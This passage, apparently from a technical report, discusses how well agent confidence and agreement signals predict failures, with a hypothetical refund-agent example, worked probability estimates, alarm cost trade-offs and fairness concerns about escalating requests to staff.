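| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% | 0.093 | 0.210 |

Keeping the agent's doubt in the history made its confidence much more accurate but raised its success rate by only about two points. Most of the gain in success came from reconsidering, and part of the gain from reconsidering came from the extra computation. On ALFWorld, the full method gained 10.7 points, and sampling alone gained 5.9.

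Zhang and colleagues report that the method corrected 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and spoiled 3.6% of its successes. Taken literally, those percentages would raise the success rate by only about 3 points. The reported gain is 10.7 points, exactly 14.3 minus 3.6, so both figures are almost certainly percentages of all tasks. In that case, the method corrected about 39% of failures and spoiled about 6% of successes. If those rates held elsewhere, the method would help any agent that failed more than about 13% of the time, by Vasudev and colleagues' formula for interventions.

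Reconsidering can also make the signal less reliable. It often raised the agent's confidence more in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded, because the agent convinced itself that a mistaken plan was right. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation". An operator should therefore record the agent's confidence both before and after it reconsiders. The method works less well with models below about 7 billion parameters, and it can cause sudden delays that a customer in a live chat would notice.

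Other methods combine the uncertainty from separate steps into one estimate for the run. Lin and colleagues describe several in their survey. One, called SAUP, adds up the uncertainty of the steps, giving more weight to those that matter most in the situation. Another uses a network of probabilities to estimate which stage of a system caused a failure. A third, by Tran-Truong and Le, treats the agent as moving between a few states and calculates its chance of success from each one.

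Suppose the refund agent is either searching or ready to decide. At each step while searching, it has a 70% chance of becoming ready, a 20% chance of continuing to search and a 10% chance of failing. Once ready, it has a 90% chance of succeeding, a 5% chance of returning to the search and a 5% chance of failing. If S and D are the chances of eventual success from the two states, then

S = 0.2 × S + 0.7 × D

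D = 0.9 + 0.05 × S

The solution is S = 0.82 and D = 0.94. The operator can get an estimate at any step without querying the model, but the estimate depends on choosing the right states and on the transition rates staying the same. Lin and colleagues did not test these methods against the step-number baseline, partly because several need repeated sampling, trained weights or measurements from each stage.

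### Using a signal on a live agent

The shop can't measure agreement by running its refund agent three times on a live request, because the customer might receive three refunds. Mehta's agents only searched and read a fixed set of documents, so repeating a run changed nothing. The shop could instead run three copies up to the first payment or email, compare what they propose, and let one of them proceed. This triples the cost of the model calls and delays the reply until the slowest copy has finished. It also wouldn't catch the wrong refund for the uncomfortable headphones, because all three copies would retrieve the faulty lesson from memory and probably agree to pay. The agent's stated confidence might not reveal the error either, since the agent would be following what looked like a clear rule.

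Timing is a problem for all three signals. Mehta found that agreement at the second step predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. In Zhang and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, the ordinary agent's stated confidence at its last step had an AUROC of 0.91, far above the 0.53 and 0.29 that Lin and colleagues found across all steps. Zhang and colleagues used larger models, which may explain part of the difference. Predicting the outcome at the last step is also much easier because the agent has seen how the task went, but by then it is too late to change the result.

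Agents often make their first mistake early and with high confidence. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, Qwen made its first error about 35% of the way through, with an average stated confidence of 0.86 in that action. Llama made its first error about 20% of the way through, with an average confidence of 0.84. An alarm triggered by confidence below 0.8 would have missed most of these errors unless confidence varied widely. When the first error came early, Qwen's runs succeeded only 3% of the time and Llama's only 6%.

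An operator also has to weigh missed failures against false alarms. Mehta reports the share of alarms that were right and the share of failures caught for each model's best agreement measure. Those shares are equivalent to the following counts out of 200 questions.

| Model | AUROC | Wrong answers | Alarms | Wrong answers caught | False alarms | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
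| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 33 | 88 | 21 | 67 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.69 | 39 | 62 | 22 | 40 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 44 | 49 | 22 | 27 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 57 | 43 | 31 | 12 | 26 |

These answers are the majority from ten runs, so every alarm required ten runs. With Claude, staff would have checked 88 answers to find 21 mistakes, while 88 answers chosen at random would have contained about 15. Mehta chose the best measure for each model based on the results, so an alarm in live use would probably do somewhat worse.

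The value of such an alarm depends on what a mistake costs. If a check costs $5 in staff time and always fixes the problem, Claude's alarm pays for itself only when a mistake costs more than about $21, because fewer than one alarm in four is right. For Gemini's alarm, the threshold is about $7. These figures leave out the cost of the repeated runs and of making customers wait. Either alarm could be worthwhile for a $60 refund, but neither would be for a question about opening hours.

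An alarm that checks every step has more chances to go off by mistake. If it has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps are independent, it will go off at least once in 64% of successful 20-step runs. The shop could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more failures, or it could check only before payments and emails.

Mehta also warns that a filter based on agreement may reject requests from some groups more often, such as those written in minority languages. The shop's overall accuracy would look better while those customers waited longer for staff. To notice this, the shop would have to compare the share of requests it passes to staff across languages and types of request.
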